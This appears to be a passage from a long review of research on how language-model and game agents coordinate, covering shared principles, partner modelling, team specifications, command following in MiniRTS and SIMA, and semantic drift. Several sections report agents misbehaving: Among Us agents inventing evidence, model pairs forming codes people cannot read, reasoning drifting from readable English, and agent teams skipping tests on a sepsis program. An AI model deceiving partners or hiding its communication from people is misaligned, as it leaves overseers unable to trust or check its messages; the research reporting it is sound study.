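In Brittle Bridge, two players have to cross a bridge that collapses if both are on it for more than one turn in a row. Players lose 1,000 points for a collapse and 1 point for each turn. The text doubled Grok's failure rate but raised its average score, because it replaced collapses with failures that lost fewer points. Without the text, Grok failed in seven of its 50 games, and seven collapses account for 140 of the roughly 150 points it lost on average. With the text, there can't have been any collapses, since even one would have lowered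 the average by 20 points. The players sometimes failed because each waited for the other to go first. Two Waymo cars did much the same at a narrow passage in a video that Hayler and colleagues cite.

Code agents gained little overall. In Cat and Dog, the average score for programs by different models rose from −0.51 to 4.46, and the text also led agents to choose the 1.01-point lever over the red arrow. In most other games the changes were small or within the margin of error. The text changed the programs, but they often failed to handle unusual situations. In Tiny Hanabi Fixed, the average across models fell from 9.53 to 7.10, below the safe 8 points, because the text discouraged an alphabetical code that nearly every program had already been using.

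Neither version improved text agents' scores in a reduced form of Hanabi with three colours, three ranks and a single life. In one failed game, Gemini 3 Pro hinted "1" to point out a newly drawn red 1, but the hint also touched a useless yellow 1. GPT-5.2 assumed a partner would never hint at a useless card, an H-Group convention that nobody had mentioned. It played the older card, the yellow 1, and the game ended with a score of zero.

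### Whether too much caution is the better mistake

Hayler and colleagues acknowledge that the text can make agents too cautious, and say Off-Belief Learning would have the same weakness in the repeated game. They still prefer excessive caution to the usual failure, in which agents rely on arbitrary conventions and lose heavily.

Brittle Bridge supports the principles, because wasting a few turns does far less harm than a collapse. Grok's results as a text agent in Tiny Hanabi Fixed also support them. Its average score barely changed, from 7.80 to 7.78, but the share of games in which it scored zero fell from 21 percent to about 3 percent, so someone who cares about reliability would prefer the second result.

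The defence is much weaker for repeated signalling. Suppose Alice uses the same code in every round, and Bob ends the first round for 0.5 points and sees which answer was right. If he then follows her code, they earn 0.5 + 9 × 10 = 90.5 points in total. If he misreads it in the second round, they lose 10 points, and Alice can return to the safe option for the last eight rounds, which gives them 0.5 − 10 + 40 = 30.5. Let r be the probability that Bob picks up the code. Trying the code earns 30.5 + 60r on average and playing safe throughout earns 50, so the code is worth trying if r is above about 0.33, compared with 0.75 in the single-round game.

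Grok's score of 95.8 points exaggerates how many points are lost by using the text, because Grok was playing with a copy of itself. Programs by different models averaged only 25.5 points in this game without the text and 36.2 with it. But the agents gave up a chance to score about 90 points by learning from each other, which didn't require a code agreed in advance.

The hand-written text makes no allowance for this. After one round, Bob has seen what Alice's signal means, but her code still fails the test because an equivalent one could have replaced it. An exception for conventions that have already worked in the current game might help. The learned sentence seems more permissive, since a code both players have seen in use is no longer an unstated rationale. But the search that produced it used two games in which a wrong assumption does a lot of damage, so sentences that encourage taking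 a chance would have had little advantage.

### Working out how the partner thinks

Agents that meet repeatedly can also learn about each other without a shared text. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, studied a game in which two players choose A or B in each of 15 rounds and earn 5 points whenever their choices differ. The players start from a round in which both made the same choice.

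A level-0 agent responds to what its partner did last, so it switches. A level-1 agent expects its partner to switch, so it stays. A level-2 agent expects its partner to reason like a level-1 agent and stay, so it switches. When one player switches and the other stays, they earn the full 75 points. They earn nothing if both are level-0, because they keep switching together, or if both are level-1, because each waits for the other to move. Reasoning further ahead helps only if it leads an agent to choose differently from its partner.

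The researchers' adaptive agent keeps a model of each level and checks which one best predicts its partner's moves. It scored between 70 and 75 points with partners at any fixed level. When paired with a copy of itself, it scored zero if it always used the most accurate model so far, but about 68 if it chose a model at random, with better odds for the more accurate ones. Two copies that follow the same fixed rule probably keep making the same choice, and a random draw lets their choices differ. One of GPT-5.2's Brittle Bridge programs also used randomness, making a player wait for a random time after both players had stepped onto the bridge.

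The tests with fixed levels were easy in one respect, because the adaptive agent's list of models always included the right one. In Overcooked, Mu and colleagues also paired it with two partners the list didn't cover, a planning program and an agent trained by reinforcement learning. With these partners, the better version of the adaptive agent completed the task in 48.1 steps on average, barely fewer than the 49.1 the reinforcement-learning agent needed across its own pairings.

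Correctly identifying what a partner is doing is also not enough. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, built a cooking agent that estimates which task its partner is working on, such as chopping or washing plates. After each move, it updates the probability of every task s:

new probability of s ∝ old probability of s × probability of the partner's moves if it were doing s

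If the agent's estimate has been stable and confident, and the partner then does something unlikely under it, the agent drops its own task and queries the language model for a new plan.

The researchers compared it with ProAgent, an earlier language-model agent that doesn't interrupt itself in this way. In an open kitchen, the two agents identified the partner's task correctly 79 and 78 percent of the time. But when its estimate was right, ProAgent chose or continued an unsuitable task at 41 percent of decision points, compared with 20 percent for the new agent. Like Gemini 3 Pro with the light switch, ProAgent often had the relevant information but did not act on it.

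Choosing the right moment to replan also let the new agent replan less often. With one group of partners, it replanned about twice per game and scored 1,533, while an agent that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and scored 1,490. However, Goel and colleagues had to define the list of tasks by hand, and agents trained by reinforcement learning still scored higher in most settings. The new agent scored close to zero in a layout where the two cooks depend closely on each other.

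Partner modelling becomes more useful the longer two agents play together, but it would not help in a single round of Cat and Dog, because Bob has no earlier behaviour to learn from. Principles in the prompt are most useful when agents meet only once.

### Mixed teams that can talk

Agents that can exchange messages could agree on a code instead of guessing one. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested this in a long survival game where teams of three explore, craft tools and fight. Some targets require two or three players to act at the same moment, or one player to finish what another has started. The researchers scored this joint work separately from ordinary progress.

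On the hardest setting, a team of three Gemini 3.1 Pro agents earned 17.5 percent of the available coordination reward with messages and 5.3 percent without them. The agents used messages mainly to propose shared targets, assign jobs and agree on timing.

The researchers then formed six teams from different models and compared each team with the average its three models had achieved when each played with copies of itself. All six did worse on coordination, by 3.3 percentage points on average, although ordinary progress rose by 1.1 points. Results also depended on which model took which role. A team of Gemini and two smaller Gemma models scored 5.0 percent with Gemini as the warrior and 8.6 percent with Gemini as the miner, compared with an expected 11.9 percent.

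Tessera and colleagues suggest that mixed teams may have trouble aligning their conventions or plans. A simpler possibility is that the joint task fails whenever one member fails. In that case, a team with one strong and two weak players would score below the average of the three unmixed teams, even if all its members used the same conventions. In Hanabi, mixed teams of o4-mini and Grok-3-mini scored between the two unmixed teams. Testing a shared text in the survival game would help show which explanation is right, because better principles should resolve clashing conventions but not make up for a weak teammate.

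### A written specification and a named lead

At the bridge and in the A-or-B game, identical agents got stuck because they all followed the same rule. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in larger teams, and its results suggest that giving every agent the same instruction is sometimes the wrong remedy. Each team consisted of copies of one Claude model, so the study did not test unfamiliar partners.

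In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions set two conflicting goals, to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27 of them, for an average cost of about $1,445 per patient.

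A single agent usually favoured catching cases. A team of one manager and eight programmers, with each programmer responsible for one part of the software, caught fewer. The difference was 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, and about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 and 5 points for two weaker models. Team members were less likely than a single agent to test the complete program, and less likely to fix it if they saw that it missed patients.

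The researchers tried several written instructions. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap. Neither did having the agents review one another's work. Two measures did more:

| Change to the team | Average gain in sepsis cases caught |
|---|---|
| Manager writes a safety specification for everyone | 15 points |
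| Manager names one programmer as safety lead, free to edit any file | 26 points |
| Both | 32 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The specification and the lead seem to work in different ways. Increases in testing and in finding and fixing faults statistically accounted for 76 percent of the lead's effect but only 6 percent of the specification's. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the specification made each programmer more cautious in their own part. The researchers observed these behaviours but did not control them, so the percentages are weaker evidence than the overall gains.

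Results were less clear in a second task, a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. The lead alone added 1.5 points, the specification alone 5.3, and the two together 8.5, compared with 12.4 for a single agent.

A manager could name the lead because it had authority over the whole team. Agents from different developers have no manager, but their shared text could include a tie-breaking rule such as "the player listed first in the rules goes first". Grok 4.1 Fast wrote programs for Brittle Bridge that followed this rule without being instructed to. Its programs from separate runs crossed together every time, scoring −9, but averaged −172.5 when paired with programs by other models, which assigned the roles differently. The hand-written definition discourages such a rule because the players could swap roles. A general tie-break would still be allowed in zero-shot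 coordination because it names no particular game, but it would fail if two developers' descriptions listed the players in a different order.

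## Commands during play in a strategy game, and how joint training changes their meaning

People give commands during a game, unlike standing instructions and shared principles, which they write before play begins. A person giving a command can therefore respond to what has just happened, but the agent has to work out what a few words mean in a situation nobody described in advance.

*Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (Hu, Gong and colleagues, 2019) reports an early large test of this in MiniRTS, a small real-time strategy game. Each player starts with a town hall and a few peasants, who mine minerals and put up buildings that produce an army. The aim is to destroy the opponent's base. Spearmen are strong against cavalry, cavalry against swordmen, and swordmen against spearmen, while archers counter dragons. Players see only part of the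 map, so they have to scout before deciding what to build.

To collect examples, the researchers put two people on the same side against a programmed opponent. One person, the instructor, typed commands in free English but could not move anything. The other, the executor, controlled the units with a mouse and was told to carry out the commands rather than try to win. Instructors could warn executors who ignored them, and executors could ask for clarification. In 5,392 games, the instructors gave 76,045 commands, about 14 per game, and each command took roughly seven actions to carry out.

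The most common command was "Attack", but it was given only 527 times. Others were harder to interpret, such as "Send all but 1 peasant to mine" and "If attacked retreat south". The researchers then trained two models to imitate the people, one to choose commands and the other to carry them out.

### Which command applies to which unit

The executor considers the last five commands separately for each unit, because always obeying only the latest one would cause obvious mistakes. If the instructor says "keep scouting" and then "build 3 peasants", the scout should carry on and the town hall should start training peasants.

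The model turns each command into a list of numbers, c, which reflects its words, its place in the sequence and how long ago it was given. Another list, u, describes the unit, including its position, health and recent actions. Multiplying matching entries and adding the results gives a score, u · c, for how relevant the command is to that unit. Softmax, with β = 1, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, as it did for instructRL's prior.

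Each unit's summary of its orders is the weighted sum Σ wᵢcᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of command i. If the scout scores 2 for "keep scouting" and 0 for "build 3 peasants", the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the older command dominates. If the town hall's scores were the reverse, it would mostly follow the newer command.

The executor combines this summary with the state of the game and picks one of seven types of action for the unit: idle, continue, gather, attack, train a unit, construct a building or move. It then picks a target suited to that type, such as an enemy to attack or a place to go. A separate yes-or-no prediction can make all units carry on as before. When the researchers let the executor see only the current command, its win rate fell from 57.9 to 52.9 percent.

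### Whole commands, separate words and word order

The researchers compared three ways of turning a command's text into numbers. The simplest treats each command as an indivisible symbol, so "build 2 archers" and "build 3 archers" are represented as unrelated. The second, a bag of words, represents each word as a list of numbers and adds the lists together, ignoring word order. The third uses a recurrent network, which reads the words in order. The table shows results against an agent that imitated the human executors' actions without using commands.

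| How the executor reads commands | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses no commands | 41.2% | 40.7% | 18.1% |
| As indivisible symbols | 49.6% | 37.9% | 12.5% |
| As a bag of words | 54.2% | 33.9% | 11.9% |
| In word order | 57.9% | 30.5% | 11.7% |

The first row is the agent without commands playing itself, so the right comparison for the other win rates is 41.2 percent, not 50.

Reading the words in a command helps because people reuse words far more often than whole sentences. The data contain 50,669 different commands, which appear 1.5 times each on average, but only 5,007 different words, which appear about 97 times each. A model that treats each command as a single symbol can learn little from a command it sees once, and Hu and colleagues replaced its rare commands with a single "unknown" symbol. By contrast, a model that reads words learns something about dragons from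 every command that mentions one.

The 500 most common commands make up at most about 35 percent of the total, going by the published counts for the top hundred. In the test games, the instructor model chose only from those 500, so the executor never had to follow a completely new sentence. The advantage it gained from reading the words must have come largely from what it learned from the rarer commands during training.

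Word order matters for pairs such as "attack the dragon with the archer" and "attack the archer with the dragon", which a bag-of-words model represents identically. The evidence that using word order helped is weaker. The model that used it had a win rate 3.7 percentage points higher than the bag-of-words model, but the two were almost equally good at predicting what human executors did.

Similarly, a larger set of commands helped the instructor model only when it represented how the commands were related. With the best executor, an instructor that treated commands as separate symbols won 49.7 percent of games when choosing from 250 commands and 43.1 percent when choosing from 500. For an instructor that took word order into account, the win rate rose from 55.4 to 57.9 percent.

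Hu and colleagues also saw failures in which the executor acted without any command or the instructor ordered attacks with units it did not have. The win rates show that language is a useful link between a planner and a controller. They do not measure how well a person could command the executor, because trained models filled both roles in these tests.

Designers of later strategy-game agents kept this division of work and added language models. *Adaptive Command* (2025) uses one to turn a person's commands into policy changes in StarCraft II, a much larger commercial game. In *JEV-Star* (2026), a language model writes guidance for a fast controller, such as "start the natural around 19 workers", which means building a second base when the player has about 19 workers. In the recorded game, the controller ordered the base about 80 seconds later and eventually won.

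### When a winning pair changes what the words mean

A model that imitates people is unlikely to play much better than they do. The obvious next step is to train the instructor and executor together and reward both for winning. However, because the reward depends only on the result of the game, it does not fall if the instructor starts using "swordman" to order spearmen and the executor learns to build spearmen in response.

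In *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021) study semantic drift, in which agents come to use messages in ways that no longer fit their original meaning. The result resembles the private conventions of self-play, except that the words had a public meaning before training. A new instructor, such as a person, would still rely on that meaning, and the executor would misunderstand.

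Their simplest example is a game in which the instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends either "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes the red or blue button. Both succeed if the executor pushes red for a triangle or blue for a square.

Let I be the probability that the instructor sends the message that literally names the right button. Let E be the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both use the words literally or if both reverse them:

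success = I · E + (1 − I)(1 − E)

Training changes I and E in whichever direction raises success. Apart from a constant that affects only the speed, the changes are:

- dI/dt = E − ½
- dE/dt = I − ½

The instructor therefore becomes more literal as long as the executor obeys more than half the time. The executor becomes more obedient only if the instructor picks the literally correct message more than half the time. Adding the two equations, and then subtracting one from the other, shows where this leads:

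- d(I + E − 1)/dt = I + E − 1
- d(I − E)/dt = −(I − E)

The difference between I and E shrinks, while their sum keeps moving further from 1. Both probabilities end at 1 if the sum starts above 1, and at 0 if it starts below 1, in which case every message comes to mean its opposite. Jacob and colleagues prove this as the first of two propositions.

Suppose the executor starts at 0.6, so it obeys more than half the time. The table tracks two pairs, one whose instructor starts at 0.3 and one whose instructor starts at 0.45.

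| Training time | I and E, first pair | Success | I and E, second pair | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 and 0.60 | 46% | 0.45 and 0.60 | 49% |
| 0.55 | 0.33 and 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 and 0.59 | 50% |
| 1.5 | 0.24 and 0.31 | 60% | 0.60 and 0.63 | 52% |
| End | 0 and 0 | 100% | 1 and 1 | 100% |

In the first pair, where the sum is 0.9, the instructor begins to adapt to the executor, but the executor adapts faster to the instructor's mistakes. Once E falls below one half, the instructor also does better by reversing the words. In the second pair, where the sum is 1.05, the instructor's value rises above one half while the executor is still mostly obedient, so the words keep their literal meanings.

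Both pairs end with a perfect score, and the first pair improves faster. But if someone took over from the first instructor and said "push red", the agent would push blue every time.

### One executor for two instructors

As a remedy, Jacob and colleagues propose training the executor with several instructors who have different goals. In the small game, they add a second task with the buttons swapped, so that a triangle calls for blue and a square for red. Each task has its own instructor, and both instructors share the executor.

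Let I₁ and I₂ be the probabilities that the first and second instructors say "push red" for a triangle and "push blue" for a square. If the words keep their meanings, the first instructor should end at 1 and the second at 0. Training now follows these equations:

- dI₁/dt = ½(E − ½)
- dI₂/dt = −½(E − ½)
- dE/dt = ½(I₁ − I₂)

Suppose both instructors start at 0.3 and the executor at 0.6. When shown a triangle, both instructors say "push blue" 70 percent of the time, which is usually wrong for the first task and usually right for the second. Obeying helps in one task exactly as much as it hurts in the other, so the executor initially has no reason to change.

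The instructors do have a reason to change. Since the executor obeys 60 percent of the time, the first does better by saying "push red" more often for triangles, and the second by saying it less often. I₁ rises above I₂, obedience starts to pay, and E rises too. Solving the equations gives

E(t) = ½ + ½(E₀ − ½)(exp(t/√2) + exp(−t/√2))

until a probability reaches its limit. E₀ is the executor's starting value, and the instructors' starting value has dropped out. An executor that begins above one half always ends at 1, which is the second proposition.

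A reversed code is just as rewarding when both instructors share an executor. If the executor always pushed the opposite button, both instructors could adapt and still win every round. Sharing the executor changes the start of training, when the bias the instructors have in common no longer pulls the executor away from the public meaning.

The proof therefore depends on the instructors starting alike. With an executor at 0.6, the same equations lead to drift if the first instructor starts more than about 0.14 below the second, because their biases no longer cancel. The agents are also very simple. Each has a single adjustable number, so the only possible drift is a reversal of meaning, and the two messages can never come to mean the same thing. Jacob and colleagues leave more complex agents to future work and use MiniRTS for evidence that the remedy works outside this small game.

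### Testing the remedy in MiniRTS

The researchers started with an instructor and executor that imitated the human players, then used reinforcement learning to train them to win. They limited the instructor to the 500 most common commands, so it could only send sentences that people had used, but the meaning of those sentences could still drift.

The researchers created different goals by changing how much damage each unit does to the others. In one variant, swordmen and dragons swap attack strengths, as do spearmen and cavalry. The shared executor trained on the original game and two variants, with a separate instructor for each. The instructors started as identical copies, as the proof requires.

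In the original game, the imitating pair won 30.3 percent of its games against programmed opponents. After 15,000 training games, a pair trained together on the original game alone won 65.7 percent. The shared executor and its instructor won 76.5 percent after the same number of games in each of the three versions. In one other variant, however, the pair trained on that variant alone did better than the pair with the shared executor.

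The more revealing test replaced the instructor with one the executor had not trained with. One replacement was the original instructor, which imitated human commands. The others had learned to command in variants of the game that neither executor had played. The table gives the percentage of games won, with the number of training games at the top of each column.

| New instructor | One version, 15,000 | One version, 45,000 | Three versions, 15,000 each | Three versions, 45,000 each |
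|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator of people, original game | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 | 67.2 |
| Trained on variant D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 89.1 |
| Trained on variant E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 | 76.6 |
| Trained on variant F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 | 92.3 |

With 15,000 games in each version, the shared executor is 12 to 15 points ahead, but it has played three times as many games in total. The two middle columns compare results at an equal total of 45,000 games, and there the lead shrinks to between 1.5 and 4.2 points. With 2,000 test games per result, the 1.5-point lead with the imitator of people could be chance, though the other three are probably real. So variety seems to help, but much of the 12-to-15-point lead could come from extra practice.

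Joint training also made the executor a better partner for the human-like instructor, despite any drift in what commands meant. That instructor won 30.3 percent of its games with the original executor and 48.4 percent with the one trained on a single version, so the executor had evidently learned useful skills and kept many of the original meanings. The instructor trained with it won 65.7 percent, but that instructor had also been learning to win, so misunderstandings may not explain the whole difference.

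The executors relied on the commands. In variant D, the shared executor won 88.3 percent of games with the instructor for that variant, 41 percent with an instructor from a different variant, and 33.2 percent with a random instructor.

Jacob and colleagues also examined what the words meant. They sampled commands to make a named unit and, when the executor made a unit, recorded which one. They then added up the probabilities of every wrong unit for every name. The total was 2.98 for the executor trained on one version and 1.98 for the shared executor. If the calculation covers all seven types of unit, the first executor made the wrong unit 43 percent of the time, averaged across the types, and the shared executor did so 28 percent of the time.

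Some of this may not be drift, because the sum includes mistakes the executor made before joint training, and a randomly sampled command might require something the executor had no building to produce. The difference between the totals is therefore better evidence of drift than either total alone.

Some words changed more than others. Spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen in the original game, so an executor that trained spearmen when told to make swordmen would win a little more often. Jacob and colleagues suggest that this pushed the meaning of "swordman" towards "spearman". In the two-message game both codes were equally good, but here the executor gains by disobeying while the instructor is still ordering the weaker unit. In a variant where the units have different strengths, the same mistake can lose its advantage, which is another reason to expect variety to help.

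### Language models that learn to stay silent

Language models know far more about ordinary word use than these small networks did, but they can still lose that knowledge once training starts. In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play a version of Among Us. Four crewmates have to complete tasks and identify a hidden imposter who kills them one by one. After someone reports a body, the players discuss what they saw and vote to eject a suspect.

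Training included a penalty for departing from the original language model's choices. Such penalties are common when language models learn from human feedback, and Hu and Sadigh's InstructPPO has a similar one. If the penalty was too weak, the agents' messages turned into random text within a few rounds of training and their play stopped improving.

When all the crewmates trained together, they sometimes learned to say nothing during discussions. The imposter was then the only player who spoke, and the others voted it out. The crewmates won nearly every game in the first stage of training, but this tactic works only if every crewmate knows it and the imposter doesn't. If a person joined as a crewmate and reported what they had seen, the others would presumably vote that person out too.

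The researchers fixed this by keeping one crewmate unchanged during training, so the others could not count on everyone adopting a new code. They describe both problems as failures they encountered while developing the method, not as results of a controlled comparison.

Even with the fix, the crewmates sometimes invented evidence. Their reward for speaking depended on whether the crew came to suspect the true imposter more, so a convincing lie about the right player earned as much as an honest report. The words kept their ordinary meanings, but a partner could not rely on the statements being true.

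Messages can remain useful to outsiders after joint training. In *Reinforcement Learning of Communication in a Mesh of Small Language Models*, Turkcan (2026) trained models both to write hints for one another and to use the hints they received, with a similar penalty for departing from the original model's language. Turkcan then combined separately trained models of different sizes into groups of eight, which solved 80.8 percent of a set of maths problems, compared with 71.7 percent for a simple majority vote without hints. The groups also gave more weight to confident answers, so the hints may explain only part of the gain. The study did not measure drift, and all the models came from one family.

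### Drift in a model's notes to itself

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering resembles a jointly trained pair, because one part of its output guides the next and the reward may depend only on the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, compared models trained this way with models that learned to imitate worked solutions to school maths problems. They trained each of three small models five times with each method. To test how readable the reasoning was, they showed parts of it to other models, which had to guess the answer that the model that wrote it would give.

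For Llama and Gemma, reasoning trained only by reward was harder to follow. Separate reward-trained runs of the same model also understood each other's reasoning less well than imitation-trained runs did, so they had probably drifted apart. Qwen showed no such loss. It could already solve many of the problems before training, while Llama and Gemma had to learn much more. The researchers conclude that drift arises when reward training has to produce new behaviour.

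Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the best reward a model can reach. Their definition of drift includes the answers as well as the reasoning, so a model that answers more reliably than people do can count as having drifted even if its reasoning reads exactly as before. They acknowledge this and still regard the change as drift, since the same words would now lead to a different answer. The theorem therefore does not establish that readable reasoning has to lower performance. In Among Us, at least, the agents failed to improve when the penalty on drift was too weak.

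### Training only one side

A simpler protection is to leave the listener unchanged, so the speaker has to use words the listener already understands. According to *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), this largely prevents drift, although a speaker can still learn to exploit oddities in how a particular listener responds.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, applied the idea to language models. They trained a small model to write advice for a larger, unchanged model and rewarded the adviser according to the larger model's result. An adviser trained with GPT-4.1 mini on tax calculations raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2 to 85.6 percent. In a programming task, an adviser trained with Gemini 2.5 Flash reduced the steps Gemini 3 Pro needed from 31.7 to 26.3 without reducing the number of problems it solved. The researchers report that advice also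 carried over between companies' models, such as from GPT to Claude, so it was evidently not a code that only the original model could understand.

*RLPE* (2026) reports less reliable transfer for a model trained to write prompts. Its prompts raised the score of the model used in training, gpt-oss-20b, by 16.8 points, and that of a larger model from the same family by 12.3. GPT-5 nano gained only 1.2 points on average, and three other models did slightly worse than with the original prompt. The prompts may have warned against mistakes specific to the gpt-oss family, which would explain the difference even if they had not acquired private meanings.

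People can also understand a trained speaker. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) trains a model to describe images so that a listener can pick out the right one, rewarding it for being understood and for being brief. In games with people, its messages became shorter and its listeners more accurate as the game went on. A speaker rewarded only for being understood was more accurate, but it used much longer messages and did not improve during the game.

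### New codes without any training

Pressure to be brief can have the opposite effect when two language models are free to agree on a code. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of models to treat an imaginary alien. One model could see the symptoms and the other knew the remedies, but every character they sent used up time. The researchers did not train the models. In some runs, the pair could talk between rounds about what had gone wrong, in a separate channel with no length limit.

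Pairs of Claude and GPT models moved away from ordinary English within 15 rounds when they had a budget of 150 characters and access to that channel. The researchers measured this by how unlikely the messages were under an older model of English text. The average score was about 1,700, compared with 320 for pairs with a budget of 2,000 characters and no such channel. Abbreviations alone would raise this score, but the researchers also report that people could not understand the resulting languages. Two weaker models, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, did not develop their own language.

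The researchers then replaced one member of a pair with a newcomer. The newcomer could see earlier messages and the actions that followed, but not the discussions in which the pair had agreed on their language. Newcomers learned the language from these examples and asked about terms they could not work out. Models too weak to invent such a language could still learn one.

A person joining the pair would probably have more trouble. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people and pairs of language models developed their own shorthand over repeated games, but mixed pairs did not.

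## Commands in three-dimensional game worlds, and transfer to games not seen in training

Jacob and colleagues rewarded their MiniRTS agents only for winning, so the agents' reward did not fall when "swordman" began to mean "spearman". The agents that DeepMind (Google DeepMind since 2023) has built for three-dimensional worlds are less likely to drift in this way, because they learn by imitating people who carried out commands or from a reward for carrying them out. Their difficulty is that they see the world only as an image, so an agent told to pick up a red cup has to find the cup on the screen and work out which controls will grab it.

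Such an agent may face an unfamiliar world, with new objects, menus and rules. It may also take commands from an unfamiliar person, who may phrase requests differently or have a different idea of when a task is finished. An agent can handle one of these changes but not the other, and tests have mostly measured them one at a time.

### Learning from people's judgements

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Interactive Agents Team, 2022) used the Playhouse, a simulated house full of objects to pick up and move. Pairs of people first played there in five-minute sessions. One player, the setter, gave tasks and asked questions, and the other, the solver, responded. Setters either chose their own requests or followed a general prompt, such as asking the solver to hand them something.

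An agent then learned the solver's part by imitation. One part of its network processes the image, and another turns the setter's words into lists of numbers. A transformer combines the two. This type of network weighs how relevant each piece of its input is to the others. A memory carries information forward over time.

Imitation alone eventually stopped improving the agent. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but nobody could write a program that recognises success for every request a person might make, so the researchers had people watch recordings and mark the moments when the solver got closer to its goal or further from it. They collected 5.1 million marks on about 365,000 recordings.

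From these marks, a second network learned to give each moment a value, U, for how well the solver was doing. It treats a positive mark between two moments as evidence that the later one is better, and a negative mark as evidence that it is worse:

P(later moment is better) = 1 / (1 + exp(U(earlier) − U(later)))

The agent's reward at each step is the change in U, so its total reward is U at the end minus U at the start. Suppose the setter asks for a tissue roll in the bathtub. Picking up the roll raises U, and dropping it on the floor lowers U by about as much, so the agent can't collect points by repeatedly picking it up and dropping it.

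The value also has to depend on the request. For about a third of the recordings, the researchers created a false example by attaching a different instruction or a different spoken answer. The network learned from these to assign a low value to tidy, purposeful behaviour that isn't what the setter asked for.

In the final test, people gave the agent commands and questions live, about 3.5 in each five-minute session, and judged the results themselves. They counted 89 percent as successful, which was 93 percent of the rate for human solvers, so the human rate was about 96 percent. If failures are independent, the gap widens over a series of commands, and the agent would complete three in a row about 70 percent of the time, compared with about 88 percent for a person.

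This is strong evidence that the agent could work with people, because the person who gave each command also decided whether the agent had carried it out. It is weaker evidence that the agent could work with strangers, since some of the same people may have helped produce the training data. The tests also took place in a familiar house.

Another result shows why people had to make the judgements. The researchers trained a separate agent on six simple types of task, such as lifting or counting objects, using a program that detected success. The agent did well on these tasks but poorly when people judged its behaviour in 162 situations from sessions in which setters had tried to challenge an agent.

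### From one house to many games

Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, moved from the Playhouse to commercial games. Their agent, SIMA (Scalable Instructable Multiworld Agent), trained in research environments and in games such as No Man's Sky, in which players explore planets, and Valheim, a survival game inspired by Norse mythology. Google DeepMind (2024) stressed in its announcement that the aim was to follow instructions, not to achieve high scores.

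The researchers collected examples in two ways. Some people played freely, and annotations added afterwards described what they had done. Others worked in pairs, sharing one view of the game, with a setter giving commands to a solver. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), a report on the next version of the agent, explains that the second way is better for learning what commands mean, because a setter's command always comes before the actions it causes, while a description written afterwards may not match what the player was trying to do.

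SIMA starts from two pretrained networks, one trained to match images with text and the other to predict video. Transformers combine these networks' output with the command and a memory of earlier moments. The agent produces eight keyboard-and-mouse actions at a time. The games don't pause while it calculates, so it learns to predict the actions a person took slightly after each image.

SIMA mostly handles commands that take less than about 10 seconds to complete, such as "go to your ship", so users have to break longer tasks into steps.

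### Obeying the command or following the scene

An agent can appear to follow a command that had no effect on its behaviour. In a kitchen with a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent trained on examples of people cooking may cut the carrot whatever the command. Abi Raad and colleagues therefore trained and tested a control agent without commands, using the same gameplay for training.

They compared the two agents with people on a set of tasks in No Man's Sky. Judges with at least 16 hours' experience of the game watched the recordings, without knowing that some of the players were human:

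| Player | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Experienced people | 60% |
| SIMA | 34% |
| Agent without commands | 11% |

SIMA succeeded three times as often as the control, so it was using the commands. The scene alone could have been enough for up to about a third of SIMA's successes, though the two agents may not have succeeded at the same tasks. The control also did very poorly in the other games and environments.

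People scored only 60 percent, partly because the judges failed any player who did something irrelevant before completing the task. One person failed for opening the starship menu before recharging a mining beam. This strictness makes the test a good measure of obedience, but someone giving commands in a real game might not mind the extra step.

The full evaluation had 1,485 tasks in seven environments. Research environments reported directly whether the agent had succeeded. In No Man's Sky and Valheim, software could often detect success from a message on the screen, such as one confirming that the player had collected wood. People judged success in much of the rest. Some research tasks included decoy objects, and the agent failed immediately if it touched one. Others interrupted one command with a new one to test whether the agent would switch.

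The researchers also strengthened the effect of commands while the agent was playing. The agent computes a score for each action twice, once with the command and once without it, and then adjusts the first score:

adjusted score = score with command + λ · (score with command − score without command)

Here λ sets how much to amplify the difference the command makes. Suppose the command is "pick up the plate", and treat picking up the plate and cutting the carrot as single actions. With these invented scores and λ = 1, the adjustment works as follows:

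| Action | Without command | With command | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the carrot | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Pick up the plate | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.8 |

Before the adjustment, cutting the carrot scores slightly higher than picking up the plate. If these are the only two options and softmax turns their scores into probabilities, the adjustment raises the chance of picking up the plate from 48 to 86 percent.

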